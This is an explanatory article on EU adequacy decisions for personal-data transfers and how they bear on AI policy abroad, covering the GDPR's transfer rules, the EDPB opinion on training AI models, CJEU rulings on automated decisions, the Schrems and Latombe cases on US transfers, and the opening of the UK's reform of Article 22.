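# EU data adequacy decisions and other countries' AI policy

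## What an adequacy decision is and which AI rules it covers

An adequacy decision is a formal finding by the European Commission, the EU's executive, that a place outside the EU protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to that of EU law. A company in Paris can then send customer records there as freely as it sends them to Berlin. Besides a whole country, the finding can cover a territory, a single sector of a country's economy or an international organisation, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining data adequacy*.

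Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable person, and many AI systems use it. Developers train language models on web pages that contain people's names and opinions, and banks and employers use software to score applicants from their personal details. A government that has an adequacy decision, or wants one, therefore has a reason to keep its rules on both practices close to the EU's. How much of its AI policy this affects depends on what the Commission considers when it assesses adequacy.

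### Why the EU restricts exports of personal data

The rules on exports stand in Chapter V of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Their purpose, under Article 44, is that people should not lose the protection of the GDPR because somebody has moved their data. Without such a rule, a firm could escape most of the law by renting a server abroad. The conditions apply again if the recipient passes the data on from one "third country" to another. (A third country is any country outside the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.)

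An exporter meets the conditions if the Commission has adopted an adequacy decision for the destination. Otherwise, the exporter can sign standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms that the Commission has approved, or a multinational can bind its own branches to internal rules that a data protection authority has approved. There are also narrow exceptions, for instance where a person explicitly consents after being warned about the risks.

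Contracts and internal rules leave most of the work to companies. Adequacy depends on the receiving country's law and practice, which only its parliament, courts and regulators can change. It therefore gives a government a much stronger motive to legislate in a particular way than the other routes do.

### How the Commission decides

Article 45 of the GDPR and the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* page together set out the procedure.

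1. The Commission assesses the country. It has to consider the rule of law and human rights there, general and sectoral legislation (including the law on national security and on the state's access to data), the rights that people can enforce in court, the independence and powers of the data regulator, and the country's international commitments. It then proposes a decision.
2. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives an opinion on the draft. The opinion does not bind the Commission.
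3. Representatives of the member states vote on the draft. The Commission needs their approval to go on.
4. The Commission adopts the decision, which binds every member state. The text has to specify the territory and sectors it covers. From then on the European Parliament and the Council may ask the Commission to amend or withdraw it, though only on the ground that the Commission has exceeded its powers.
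5. The Commission monitors the country continuously and carries out a full review at least every four years.
6. If the country no longer meets the standard, the Commission must repeal, amend or suspend the decision as far as necessary. It can do so at once in urgent cases. The change has no retroactive effect, and the Commission must open talks with the country about a remedy.

The formal stage can be quick. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted implementing decision on adequate level of protection*, the Commission launched the procedure for Brazil on 5 September 2025 and adopted the decision on 26 January 2026. Brazil adopted a matching decision. The timing of reviews varies more than the four-year rule suggests. The Commission published its first review of the December 2021 decision on South Korea in July 2026, about seven months past the four-year mark, and the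 EDPB issued a statement on that review on 11 November. The first review of the American arrangement came after only fifteen months.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, can also end an adequacy decision, and it annulled two on the United States in the Schrems cases. If a national data protection authority finds a complaint against a decision well founded, it can take the matter to court.

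By late 2024 the European Commission had adopted adequacy decisions for Andorra, Argentina, Canada, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, Israel, the Isle of Man, Japan, Jersey, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay. Some of these are partial. Canada's covers only commercial organisations, and the American one covers only companies that have joined the Data Privacy Framework, a certification arrangement from 2023. Only the United Kingdom also has a decision for law enforcement data. In July 2025 the Commission added the European Patent Organisation, which pointed out that it was the first international organisation on the list. The Commission later added Brazil, bringing the total to sixteen countries and territories and one organisation. Kenya may join them. In their *Joint press statement* of 16 November, McGrath and Kassait (2026), representing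 the Commission and Kenya's data regulator, reported progress towards mutual recognition, which would be the first such arrangement between the EU and an African country.

### What the test asks of a country

The phrase "essentially equivalent" comes from the CJEU's first Schrems judgment (2015), which held that a third country must reach the EU's level of protection but may use different means. That leaves a lot of room for argument, so the EU's data protection authorities, working together as the Article 29 Working Party (the forerunner of the EDPB), wrote a checklist called the *Adequacy Referential* (2017) and revised it in February 2018. They meant it to guide the Commission and themselves, and to help countries that want adequacy status. They said they were not asking countries to copy the GDPR "point by point".

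Much of the checklist covers standard data protection requirements: clear legal grounds for using data, accuracy, storage limits, security, transparency towards the people concerned, and their rights to see, correct and erase data held about them. A separate chapter covers access by police and intelligence services, the issue on which the American decisions failed. A few other entries are more relevant to AI.

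Under the purpose limitation principle, a holder of data may use it later "only insofar as this is not incompatible with the purpose" for which it first processed the data. If people post photographs on a social network to show them to friends, a company that then trains a face-recognition model on those photographs has changed the purpose. A country that allowed all such reuse without further conditions would have trouble meeting this principle.

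The Working Party wrote that when data is sent on from an adequate country to another country, protection "must not be undermined by the onward transfer". The next recipient must be bound by rules that give adequate protection, which may be only contractual, and the first recipient is liable for arranging them. European data therefore cannot pass through an adequate country to AI developers elsewhere who are not bound by such rules.

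The supervisory authority must be independent and "shall neither seek nor accept instructions". It must be able to open investigations on its own initiative, and the Working Party also wanted the Commission to look at the authority's staff and budget. A government therefore cannot simply order its data regulator to be lenient with AI companies.

The Working Party's checklist covers automated decisions among its additional principles for specific types of processing. A decision made by software alone that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person is allowed only under conditions set in the country's law. Whatever those conditions are, the person must have a right to learn "the specific reasons underlying the decision and the logic involved", to correct wrong data, and to contest a decision based on wrong facts. The Working Party mentioned explicit consent and contractual necessity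 as conditions, but only as examples from European law. The checklist omits the right to human review, which the GDPR includes. A country that drops the GDPR's conditions but keeps strong safeguards can therefore make a reasonable case for adequacy from the checklist's text. That case may still fail, because the test is equivalence to EU law as a whole, and EU law on automated decisions has changed since 2018.

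### Training AI on personal data

The GDPR has no separate rules for training AI. A developer who trains on personal data needs one of the ordinary legal grounds, usually legitimate interests, because nobody can get consent from everyone who has written something online. This ground lets a company use data without consent unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh its interest.

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common European position on AI models, because the national authorities had none. The EDPB adopted its opinion on AI models, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), that December.

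The Irish authority first asked whether a finished model always falls outside the definition of personal data, and the Board answered that it does not. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, and information about people in the training data may remain "absorbed" in them. Researchers have extracted such information from some models. The Board would treat a model as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant both that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that such data appears, intentionally or by accident, in answers to queries. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so a model that anyone can download needs closer scrutiny than one that only employees can reach. The developer has to document its claim of anonymity, for instance with tests of whether an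 outsider can work out that a given person's data was in the training set. If the claim fails, the GDPR still applies to the model after training.

The Board applied the usual three-step test for legitimate interests. First, the developer must name an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real, and building a conversational agent to assist users can qualify. Second, it must show that it needs the personal data for this purpose and that no less intrusive method would work, so the amount of data it uses matters. Third, its interest must be weighed against people's rights, and the outcome depends heavily on what those people could reasonably expect. The Board listed relevant circumstances, such as whether the data was public, what privacy settings the source offered, what relationship the person had with the developer, and whether people know their data is online. If people's rights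 outweigh the developer's interest, the developer can add protective measures, but these must go beyond what the GDPR already requires. Anyone whose data a company uses on this ground has a right to object.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully and personal data remains in it, the consequences depend on the case. Another company that deploys such a model should first check, as thoroughly as the risk warrants, that the developer did not break the law in making it. If the developer has truly anonymised the model, the Board considered that the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of its later operation, since the GDPR would no longer apply to it. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to argue that their models are anonymous.

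The Board left several matters out of the Opinion while warning that they may be important. One is special category data, such as data on health, religion, ethnicity or sexuality. In a 2023 case about Meta, the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one batch and cannot separate them, the prohibition on using sensitive data covers the whole batch unless an exception applies. The exception for published data applies only if the person meant to make the information public, so public accessibility alone is not enough. These rulings are awkward for anyone who scrapes the web, arguably more so than anything in the Opinion.

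The Opinion is a framework for case-by-case judgement by European authorities, so no foreign law can match it clause for clause. But that judgement depends on certain legal rules: a ground for processing that makes the developer weigh its interest against other people's, a right to object, a limit on changing the purpose, and stricter treatment of sensitive data. The 2018 checklist contains versions of all four. A country whose authorities weigh the same factors but favour developers more would probably still qualify as adequate, while one that exempts AI training from the weighing altogether would have a much weaker case. The standard may also change, since the EU is revising the GDPR. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

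### Decisions made by machines

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

The leading case came from Germany. A lender rejected a woman's loan application after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its clients made the decisions. If that argument had succeeded, it would have left a large gap in Article 22, because the agency would not have counted as making a decision and the bank could not have explained how the score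 was calculated.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU closed a gap in Article 22 of the GDPR by interpreting "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU held that the score met the last condition because the German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

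The judges also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if the person doesn't complain. Solely automated decisions of this significance are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with proper safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the result. Decisions based on special category data face further restrictions. These rules reach well beyond credit, because many firms sell scores, rankings or risk flags that clients act on.

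A second case dealt with what the person is entitled to know. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced. Companies cannot satisfy this right by handing over a formula or describing every step of the computation, since neither would be intelligible to the person concerned. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. A company cannot refuse to explain a system because it is complex, or withhold everything to protect trade secrets.

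The explanation right fits the 2018 checklist, which already covered the reasons for a decision and the logic behind it. SCHUFA is harder for third countries because the Working Party let each country set its own conditions for automated decisions, while the judges have since described the European rule as a ban with exceptions. The texts can support either the view that an adequate country must also have a ban, or the view that it is enough for people to be able to find out about automated decisions, challenge them and win. A government that wants wider use of automated decisions has good reason to argue for the second view.

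### What the test leaves out

The adequacy test covers only personal data, so a model trained only on weather readings or protein structures raises no adequacy question, however powerful it is. Several of the largest subjects in AI policy appear in neither Article 45 nor the checklist, and the table sorts the main ones.

| AI matter | In the adequacy test? |
|---|---|
| Legal ground for training on personal data | Yes, under lawful grounds for processing |
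| Reusing data collected for something else | Yes, under purpose limitation |
| Sensitive data in training sets | Yes, under special categories |
| Passing EU data to AI developers elsewhere | Yes, under onward transfer |
| Automated decisions on credit, jobs and the like | Yes, with safeguards the person can use |
| An independent regulator for all of these | Yes |
| Copyright in training material | No |
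| Safety testing of models before release | No |
| Computing power: who may buy it, build it or export it | No |
| Liability for harm done by AI | No, except compensation for unlawful use of personal data |
| Compliance with the EU AI Act | No |

A country can keep its adequacy status without any AI statute, because neither Article 45 nor the checklist requires a general AI law. The EU's own AI Act, which attaches duties to AI systems according to the risk they pose, was adopted in 2024, after the Commission had recognised every country on its list except Brazil. A country that copied the Act word for word could still be refused adequacy if its data regulator took orders from a minister.

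The two halves of the table can overlap, though. The Commission has to consider "relevant legislation, both general and sectoral", and an AI statute becomes relevant once it changes what companies may do with personal data. A law to promote AI therefore belongs in the assessment if it lets developers use personal data without consent or removes automated decisions from the data regulator's oversight.

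### Adequacy and the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies adopting an EU standard worldwide because they want to sell in the EU and find it cheaper to run one version of a product than two. This requires no action by foreign governments. People often use the term more broadly for the spread of EU rules. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, names two conditions from Bradford's account: producers cannot easily turn away from the EU market, and they cannot easily separate what they supply there from what they supply elsewhere. He counts the adoption of GDPR standards by companies such as Apple and Google as an example, and doubts that the AI Act will repeat this success.

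Writers have since broadened the term. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, sorts its uses into four: EU laws that apply directly to firms abroad, foreign legislatures that copy EU laws, companies that adopt EU rules voluntarily, and EU standards that are included in international agreements. Adequacy is closest to copying by legislatures, except that a particular body judges the copy, publishes its reasons, reviews its decision every few years and can withdraw the benefit. Chile, which Greenleaf cites as an example of a country emulating the AI Act, receives no such assessment.

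To show that adequacy had an effect, one has to look at what governments and legislatures did with their own laws, because changes in company policy can have other causes. For example, an American company might give all its users worldwide the right to object to AI training because the GDPR applies directly to how foreign companies treat people in the EU, or because a single system is more convenient. Neither reason requires the United States to have an adequacy decision.

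### How to tell whether adequacy made a difference

Four questions help show whether adequacy changed a country's rules on data and AI. What did the government plan before anybody raised adequacy? The best evidence is in consultation papers and first drafts of bills rather than later speeches. What did EU bodies say about the plan? The source matters because the Commission decides, while the EDPB and the European Parliament can only press it, and a worry in an EDPB opinion may never become a condition. What changed in the law between the first plan and the final text? And what else could explain the change? The government may have retreated because its own courts, voters or businesses objected, or because it lacked the votes. It may also have liked the European rule all along.

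The last of these questions is the hardest to answer, partly because officials who know that a proposal would endanger the data flow may drop it before writing it down, leaving no draft to compare and no warning from Brussels to quote. It is just as easy to overestimate EU pressure, because ministers who want to reject an idea for other reasons can always say that the EU would not accept it.

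## The United States: the Schrems cases and what they changed

The European Commission has found US data protection adequate three times, each time only for companies in a particular scheme: Safe Harbor (2000), its successor Privacy Shield (2016), and the Data Privacy Framework (2023). The CJEU declared the first two decisions invalid, and an appeal over the third is pending before it. The US government changed its own rules to regain adequacy, which is good evidence that the EU can use data transfers to influence a foreign government. But those changes concerned surveillance, and no EU court examined automated decisions in the United States until 2025.

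All three schemes work in much the same way, because the United States has no general federal law on how companies use personal data. A company tells the Department of Commerce that it will follow a published set of privacy principles. Joining is voluntary, but American law treats a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can act against the company. *Automated decision-making on the basis of personal data* (Bodea, Karanikolova and colleagues, 2018), a study for the European Commission, said that the Privacy Shield principles reflected the main EU rules, including purpose limitation, access to one's own data and protection when a company passes data on. None of the principles resembled Article 22 of the GDPR, on automated decisions.

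### Two annulments over surveillance

In 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection authority about Facebook, whose Irish company sent European users' data to servers in the United States. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, had just revealed how much data American intelligence agencies were collecting from internet companies. Schrems argued that American law did not protect his data from these agencies. The Irish authority rejected the complaint because the Commission had already found Safe Harbor adequate, and the Irish High Court asked the CJEU whether that finding bound the authority.

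In October 2015 the CJEU ruled that a national authority must examine a complaint about data transfers even if the Commission has adopted an adequacy decision, although only the CJEU can annul the decision. It then annulled the Safe Harbor decision. Safe Harbor bound companies but not US authorities, and companies had to set its principles aside whenever national security required it. The Commission had not established that US law limited the authorities' access to the data or gave people a remedy against it. The court held that a law giving authorities generalised access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to private life. It also held that a law giving people no way to go to court to see or erase their data violates the essence of the right to judicial protection. EU judges must review adequacy decisions strictly, the court added, because so many people's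 rights are at stake.

Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in 2016 and added an Ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The CJEU annulled it in July 2020, in Schrems II. The court found that American surveillance programmes still went beyond what was strictly necessary, notably those under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American providers. It also found that the Ombudsperson, who reported to the Secretary of State, had no power to bind the intelligence agencies, and that Europeans had no rights against those agencies that they could enforce in court. Chambers' *EU General Court upholds the EU-US Data Privacy Framework*, a short account by a Maltese law firm, also attributes the annulment to broad intelligence powers and a lack of effective judicial redress.

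The CJEU did not rule in either case on whether the commercial principles were adequate, because each decision had already failed over government access to data. So in the first twenty years of US adequacy decisions, no EU court tested the parts of the schemes that matter most for AI, such as the limits on reusing data.

### Why Schrems II also reached standard contractual clauses

After the Court of Justice invalidated Safe Harbor, Facebook told the Irish data protection authority that it relied largely on standard contractual clauses. Schrems rewrote his complaint accordingly, and the Irish High Court's questions were mostly about whether the clauses were valid.

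In Schrems II, the CJEU upheld standard contractual clauses but made them harder to use. It reasoned that Article 44 of the GDPR requires the same level of protection whether data leaves the EU under a contract or an adequacy decision, so in both cases protection must be essentially equivalent to the EU's. However, a contract between an Irish company and a Californian one binds only those two companies. It cannot stop American law from obliging the Californian company to hand data to an intelligence agency, even if the company promised not to.

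The exporter therefore has to check, together with the recipient, whether the destination's law allows the recipient to keep its promises. If it doesn't, the exporter can add protection, for instance by encrypting the data and keeping the key in Europe. If no such measure works, the exporter has to stop the transfers. If it continues, the data protection authority must suspend or prohibit the transfers and can fine the exporter.

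For transfers to the United States, this meant that contracts were not a safe alternative, because the CJEU had just found American surveillance law inadequate, and that law also applied to data sent under contracts. Companies could still sign the clauses, and thousands did, but they then had to defend their own assessment of American law. If the clauses had been unaffected, losing adequacy would have meant some paperwork for American companies, and the American government would have had much less reason to reopen its rules on intelligence.

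### What the American government changed

President Biden signed Executive Order 14086 on 7 October 2022, after talks with the Commission about a new adequacy decision that would satisfy the CJEU. The Attorney General then issued a regulation setting up a Data Protection Review Court. The journal eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* presents both as the American response to the two Schrems judgments. It is hard to find another explanation, since a body that hears complaints forwarded by foreign data regulators has few supporters in the United States.

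The order limits signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals. Agencies may collect only what they have judged necessary for an approved intelligence priority, and the collection must be proportionate to that priority, taking into account the privacy of everyone affected, whatever their nationality. EU judges also use the terms "necessary" and "proportionate" when they assess limits on fundamental rights. Agencies may not collect signals intelligence to suppress criticism, to disadvantage people because of their ethnicity or religion, or to give American companies a competitive advantage.

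Bulk collection, where an agency gathers data without picking a target in advance, faces stricter limits. Agencies may use it only if targeted collection could not reasonably obtain the information they need, and only against six kinds of threat: terrorism, espionage, weapons of mass destruction, cyber threats, threats to American or allied personnel, and transnational crime. The President may add to the list, and may keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

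A person in the EU who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to their national data protection authority, which forwards the complaint to the United States. The Civil Liberties Protection Officer, an official in the office of the Director of National Intelligence, investigates and can order the agencies to remedy any violation. The complainant or an intelligence agency can then ask the Data Protection Review Court to review the case. Three judges hear it with the help of a special advocate, and their decision binds the agencies. The Attorney General appoints the judges for renewable four-year terms from among lawyers who have not worked for the executive in the previous two years, and can dismiss them only for specific reasons such as misconduct. The complainant never learns whether an agency collected their data, only that the judges found no violation or ordered a remedy.

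The safeguards give foreigners a binding review of decisions by American intelligence agencies, which is a considerable concession. But they rest on an executive order and a regulation, so a later President could revoke them without Congress. The Commission adopted the new adequacy decision on 10 July 2023.

### The General Court upholds the framework

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who also sits on the French data protection authority, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision in September 2023. The General Court is the lower of the EU's two courts, and its rulings can be appealed to the Court of Justice on points of law. Latombe sued as a private citizen whose data online platforms send to the United States. Law firm Lewis Silkin's *Transatlantic trouble* (2025) explains that Schrems's cases reached the Court of Justice through questions from Irish judges, whereas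 Latombe challenged the Commission's decision directly, which many saw as an attempt to get a quicker answer. Ireland and the United States joined the case on the Commission's side.

The General Court of the European Union dismissed Latombe's action on 3 September 2025 (*Arrêt du Tribunal*, 2025). It did not decide whether he had the right to sue, because he would lose either way.

His main argument was that the Data Protection Review Court is neither independent nor established by law, because the Attorney General created it and Congress did not. The judges answered that the test is equivalence in substance, so what matters is whether the rules protect the review court from interference. They listed the terms of office, the limits on dismissal and the ban on agencies influencing its work. The Court of Justice of the European Union summarised the outcome in its monthly digest as a finding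 that the United States had remedied the deficiencies identified in Schrems II.

Latombe also objected that agencies can collect data in bulk without prior permission from a judge or independent authority. In a 2021 case against the United Kingdom, the European Court of Human Rights had listed such permission among the safeguards for mass interception. The General Court read Schrems II as requiring, at a minimum, judicial review afterwards, which the new body provides. It added that Latombe's complaint concerned only the initial interception, and that the need for safeguards is greater later, when analysts select and read the data.

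The General Court assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, when the Commission adopted the decision. It therefore did not consider anything the Trump administration had done since January 2025, including an executive order that, according to Lewis Silkin, had put the FTC's independence in doubt. In the first Schrems case, however, the CJEU had held that judges must also take account of what has happened since a decision. EU Law Analysis (2025) considered it uncertain whether the CJEU would follow the General Court's reasoning on appeal. The law professor Fahey, in *The Challenge to EU-US Data flows Before The General Court in Latombe*, called the court's scrutiny "light-touch", a serious criticism because the CJEU had demanded strict review. *EU-US Data Transfers* (2025), by Schrems's campaign group noyb, described the new deal as almost identical in structure to the two that the CJEU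 had annulled.

### The plea on automated decisions

Latombe's fourth plea is the part of the case that bears most directly on AI, but it has attracted little attention, and the Court of Justice left it out of its digest. He argued that the Commission should not have found the United States adequate, because the adequacy decision gives people no right to avoid decisions made solely by machines, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. The judges agreed that the Commission had not specifically dealt with such decisions, but concluded that this did not make the finding of adequacy unlawful, mainly because in their view the GDPR itself still applies in most cases.

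| Who takes the automated decision | Which rules protect the person, according to the General Court |
|---|---|
| A company in the EU that collected the data there | Article 22 |
| An American contractor acting for a company in the EU | Article 22 |
| An American company that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour | Article 22 |
| An American member of the framework that collects data in the EU without doing any of this | American laws for particular sectors |

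On this view American law has to fill only a small gap, and the judges thought it did so in the areas where automated decisions are most likely. The Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act give consumers a form of explanation and a way to contest decisions. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and the Fair Housing Act let people challenge models that discriminate against them. Health privacy rules require that medical providers receive enough information to tell patients about automated systems. None of these laws is as general as Article 22, but the judges recalled that a third country may protect people by other means if those means are effective in practice. Latombe had not disputed the Commission's description of the American laws.

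The table leaves a gap. Suppose a European recruitment agency sends a candidate's file to an American employer, which uses software to reject her for a job in Chicago. The employer is not acting for the agency, sells nothing in the EU and may not be monitoring anyone there, so Article 22 would probably not bind it, even though the framework exists to permit transfers of this kind. Title VII would help the candidate if the software discriminated against her on grounds such as race or sex, but it would not entitle her to an explanation. The judges did not discuss cases like this.

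They also did not mention the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. The Commission had assumed that the European company dealing with the customer would usually make the decision. SCHUFA weakens this assumption, because a scoring company can now count as the decision-maker. How much this matters for American firms depends on how many of them score Europeans on their own account and outside the GDPR, and nobody seems to have good figures.

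Latombe objected that the 2018 study by Bodea and colleagues, on which the Commission had relied, concerned the annulled Privacy Shield and took no account of the rapid growth of AI services since. The judges replied that nothing in the study had led the CJEU to annul Privacy Shield. They conceded that the study described the situation in 2018, not 2023, but pointed out that the Commission's 2019 review of Privacy Shield had confirmed its finding that few member companies took fully automated decisions and that those decisions generally had no legal or other effects on people. They added that Latombe had produced no evidence of such decisions since 2018 and had not adequately explained why the development of AI made the study irrelevant.

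The study is weaker support than this suggests. Bodea and colleagues learned nothing from complaints, because the bodies that handled them had no standard reporting format and had published no recent reports. Most of the experts they interviewed thought it unlikely that Privacy Shield companies were making significant automated decisions about Europeans, but warned that evidence would be hard to find because the industry was opaque. Bodea and colleagues could not estimate from market data how much European data was involved. They wrote that one could "only" assume that use was low, and recommended further monitoring. They also noted that several credit reporting companies, including Experian and FICO, had joined Privacy Shield since its first review. The study mainly showed that the extent of automated decision-making under Privacy Shield was unknown, at a time when this use of automation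 was still new.

Latombe lost his argument about automated decisions largely because the burden of proof was on him and he gave no examples. A better-prepared claimant could try again with evidence from 2026, when companies routinely use AI to screen applicants. For now, the judgment helps governments that want to avoid copying Article 22 of the GDPR, because the General Court accepted that sectoral laws can be enough. But the judges assumed that the GDPR would cover nearly all the relevant decisions, so a country whose own companies make many automated decisions about Europeans could not rely on the same reasoning.

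### The appeal

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, in case C-703/25 P, and asked the CJEU to annul the adequacy decision or else send the case back. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) sets out four grounds:

1. The General Court was wrong to accept that the Data Protection Review Court is independent even though the Attorney General appoints its judges and can dismiss them.
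2. It was wrong to treat safeguards of independence as sufficient and to disregard the fact that no statute established that body.
3. It misread Schrems II and later European case law when it held that bulk collection needs no prior authorisation.
4. It was wrong to accept the President's power to extend the list of purposes for bulk collection in secret.

None of Latombe's grounds of appeal concerns automated decisions, so the CJEU will probably not rule on Article 22, and the General Court's reasoning on it will stand until someone brings a new challenge. If Latombe wins, the CJEU will invalidate the framework for the same kind of reason as its two predecessors.

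### The Supreme Court ruling on the FTC

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court gave the framework's critics a new argument when it ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that President Trump could dismiss FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter without cause. Until then a statute had protected commissioners from being dismissed merely because the President disagreed with them.

The group Schrems founded, noyb, published *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* the same day. It argues that the EU treaties require an independent authority to oversee data protection, and that a third country needs one too because its protection must be essentially equivalent. The Commission had named the FTC as that authority and mentioned it 259 times in the 2023 decision. If the President can dismiss FTC commissioners at will, noyb argues, the agency is no longer independent and the decision has lost its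 basis. The group adds that only a unanimous change to the treaties could remove the requirement. It makes a similar argument about the Data Protection Review Court, which is part of the Justice Department and is independent only under an order that the President can change at any time. Schrems called on the Commission to withdraw the decision in an orderly way.

The EDPB did not go so far, but in July its chair, Anu Talus, wrote to ask the Commission to review the framework. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that Talus pointed to the passages where the Commission had relied on the FTC's independence, including the rule, which no longer protects commissioners, that a President could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

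Officials from both sides replied at a conference in November 2026. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the Department of Commerce, said the agency was still "fully able and obligated" to act against companies that break their promises, and that he saw no practical effect. He added that few complaints reach the FTC, since a company must first answer the complaint itself, and the person can then turn to an independent dispute body and after that to binding arbitration. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission broadly shared his confidence but said the assessment was still going on. She stressed that the ruling mainly affects the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data, and that it does not affect other transfer tools, such as standard contractual clauses.

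Greenstein's answer addresses whether the FTC can still act, but not the objection that the President could now tell it not to, for instance in a case against a company he favours. Klingvall is right that both annulments were based on government access to data, so an annulment over the FTC's independence would be new. It is still possible, because the adequacy test requires an independent regulator as well as limits on surveillance. Her point about contracts holds only while Executive Order 14086 is in force, since the order's limits on surveillance also protect data that companies send under standard contractual clauses. If the President revoked the order, transfers under both the adequacy decision and the clauses would be at risk.

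The General Court had already pointed to the Commission's duty to respond if American law changes. So far the Commission has left the decision unchanged. As of 19 November 2026, the CJEU had not ruled on Latombe's appeal, and Schrems had not filed the new challenge his lawyers were drafting based on the Supreme Court ruling. Membership had by then grown from about 2,800 companies in October 2025 to more than 3,700, so companies seem either not to expect an early collapse or to be keeping contracts in reserve, as Lewis Silkin advised.

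### The effect on American AI rules

These disputes offer no example of adequacy shaping an American AI rule, federal or state. The American concessions since 2015 concern intelligence agencies and complaints about them. The laws on automated decisions that the General Court accepted also predate the Commission's first decision on the United States by decades. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964, the Fair Housing Act in 1968, the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974.

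In 2017 the EU's Article 29 Working Party suggested exploring specific rules on automated decisions under Privacy Shield, including a right to know the logic involved and to have a decision reconsidered by non-automated means. The EDPB made a similar request in its opinion on the draft of the 2023 decision. The Commission ordered the 2018 study in response to the early doubts, then adopted the new framework without such rules. Only the Commission could grant adequacy status, and it was prepared to do so without these rules, so the American government had no reason to offer them.

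States have even less reason to legislate with adequacy in mind. The federal government runs the framework, and the Commission relied on federal statutes. Bodea and colleagues largely set state law aside because covering all fifty states was impractical. The Commission could in theory recognise a single state as a "territory" under Article 45, but it has never done so. California's rules on automated decision-making resemble parts of the GDPR, and its regulators may well have looked to Europe when they wrote them. But the state had no adequacy status to protect or win, so any borrowing would be part of the wider spread of EU ideas. A supporter of some state bill may still have used European data flows as an argument.

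The framework places some limits on how individual companies use data for AI. A member that receives European customers' records for one purpose must let those people opt out before it uses the records for a materially different one, and must get their active agreement if the data is sensitive. Training a model for an unrelated product could well count as a different purpose. A company that leaves the framework must keep applying the principles to the data it received as a member for as long as it holds that data. The FTC enforces these promises, so its independence matters for AI too. But the promises cover only data that arrives under the framework. An American developer that collects public web pages itself usually receives nothing from a European exporter, so the framework does not limit what it trains on, though the GDPR may apply to it directly.

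## The United Kingdom: rewriting the rules on automated decisions, 2021 to 2025

When the United Kingdom left the EU, it kept the GDPR as domestic law under the name UK GDPR, including Article 22 on automated decisions. In 2021 a government taskforce recommended abolishing that article to help the British AI industry. Parliament instead passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lifts the general ban on automated decisions but gives people rights against each one. Public opposition is the best-documented reason ministers gave up full abolition. Adequacy probably mattered too, more in the later stages than at the start, but the evidence is mostly indirect.

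### The proposal to abolish Article 22

Ministers were looking for ways to depart from EU data law before the Commission recognised UK data protection as adequate. In March 2021 the Digital Secretary, Oliver Dowden, said that Britain needed a "slightly less European approach to data privacy", according to Computing's *Government report on overhauling GDPR alarms privacy campaigners*. Prime Minister Boris Johnson had also asked three Conservative MPs, Iain Duncan Smith, Theresa Villiers and George Freeman, to suggest how the country could use its new freedom to regulate. They formed the Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform and published their report on 16 June 2021.

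The three MPs considered the UK GDPR prescriptive and inflexible and wanted to replace it with a "Framework of Citizen Data Rights", according to Hunton's *Government taskforce recommends UK GDPR reform*. They singled out Article 22 because they thought it held back "much-needed progress" in AI, Computer Weekly reported. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Legal developments show data privacy trust critical for tech companies* (2021) describes their fallback if ministers found abolishing the article too radical, which was to permit automated decisions and drop the right to human review. This was hardly milder, since human review is the main protection Article 22 gives people refused something by an automated decision.

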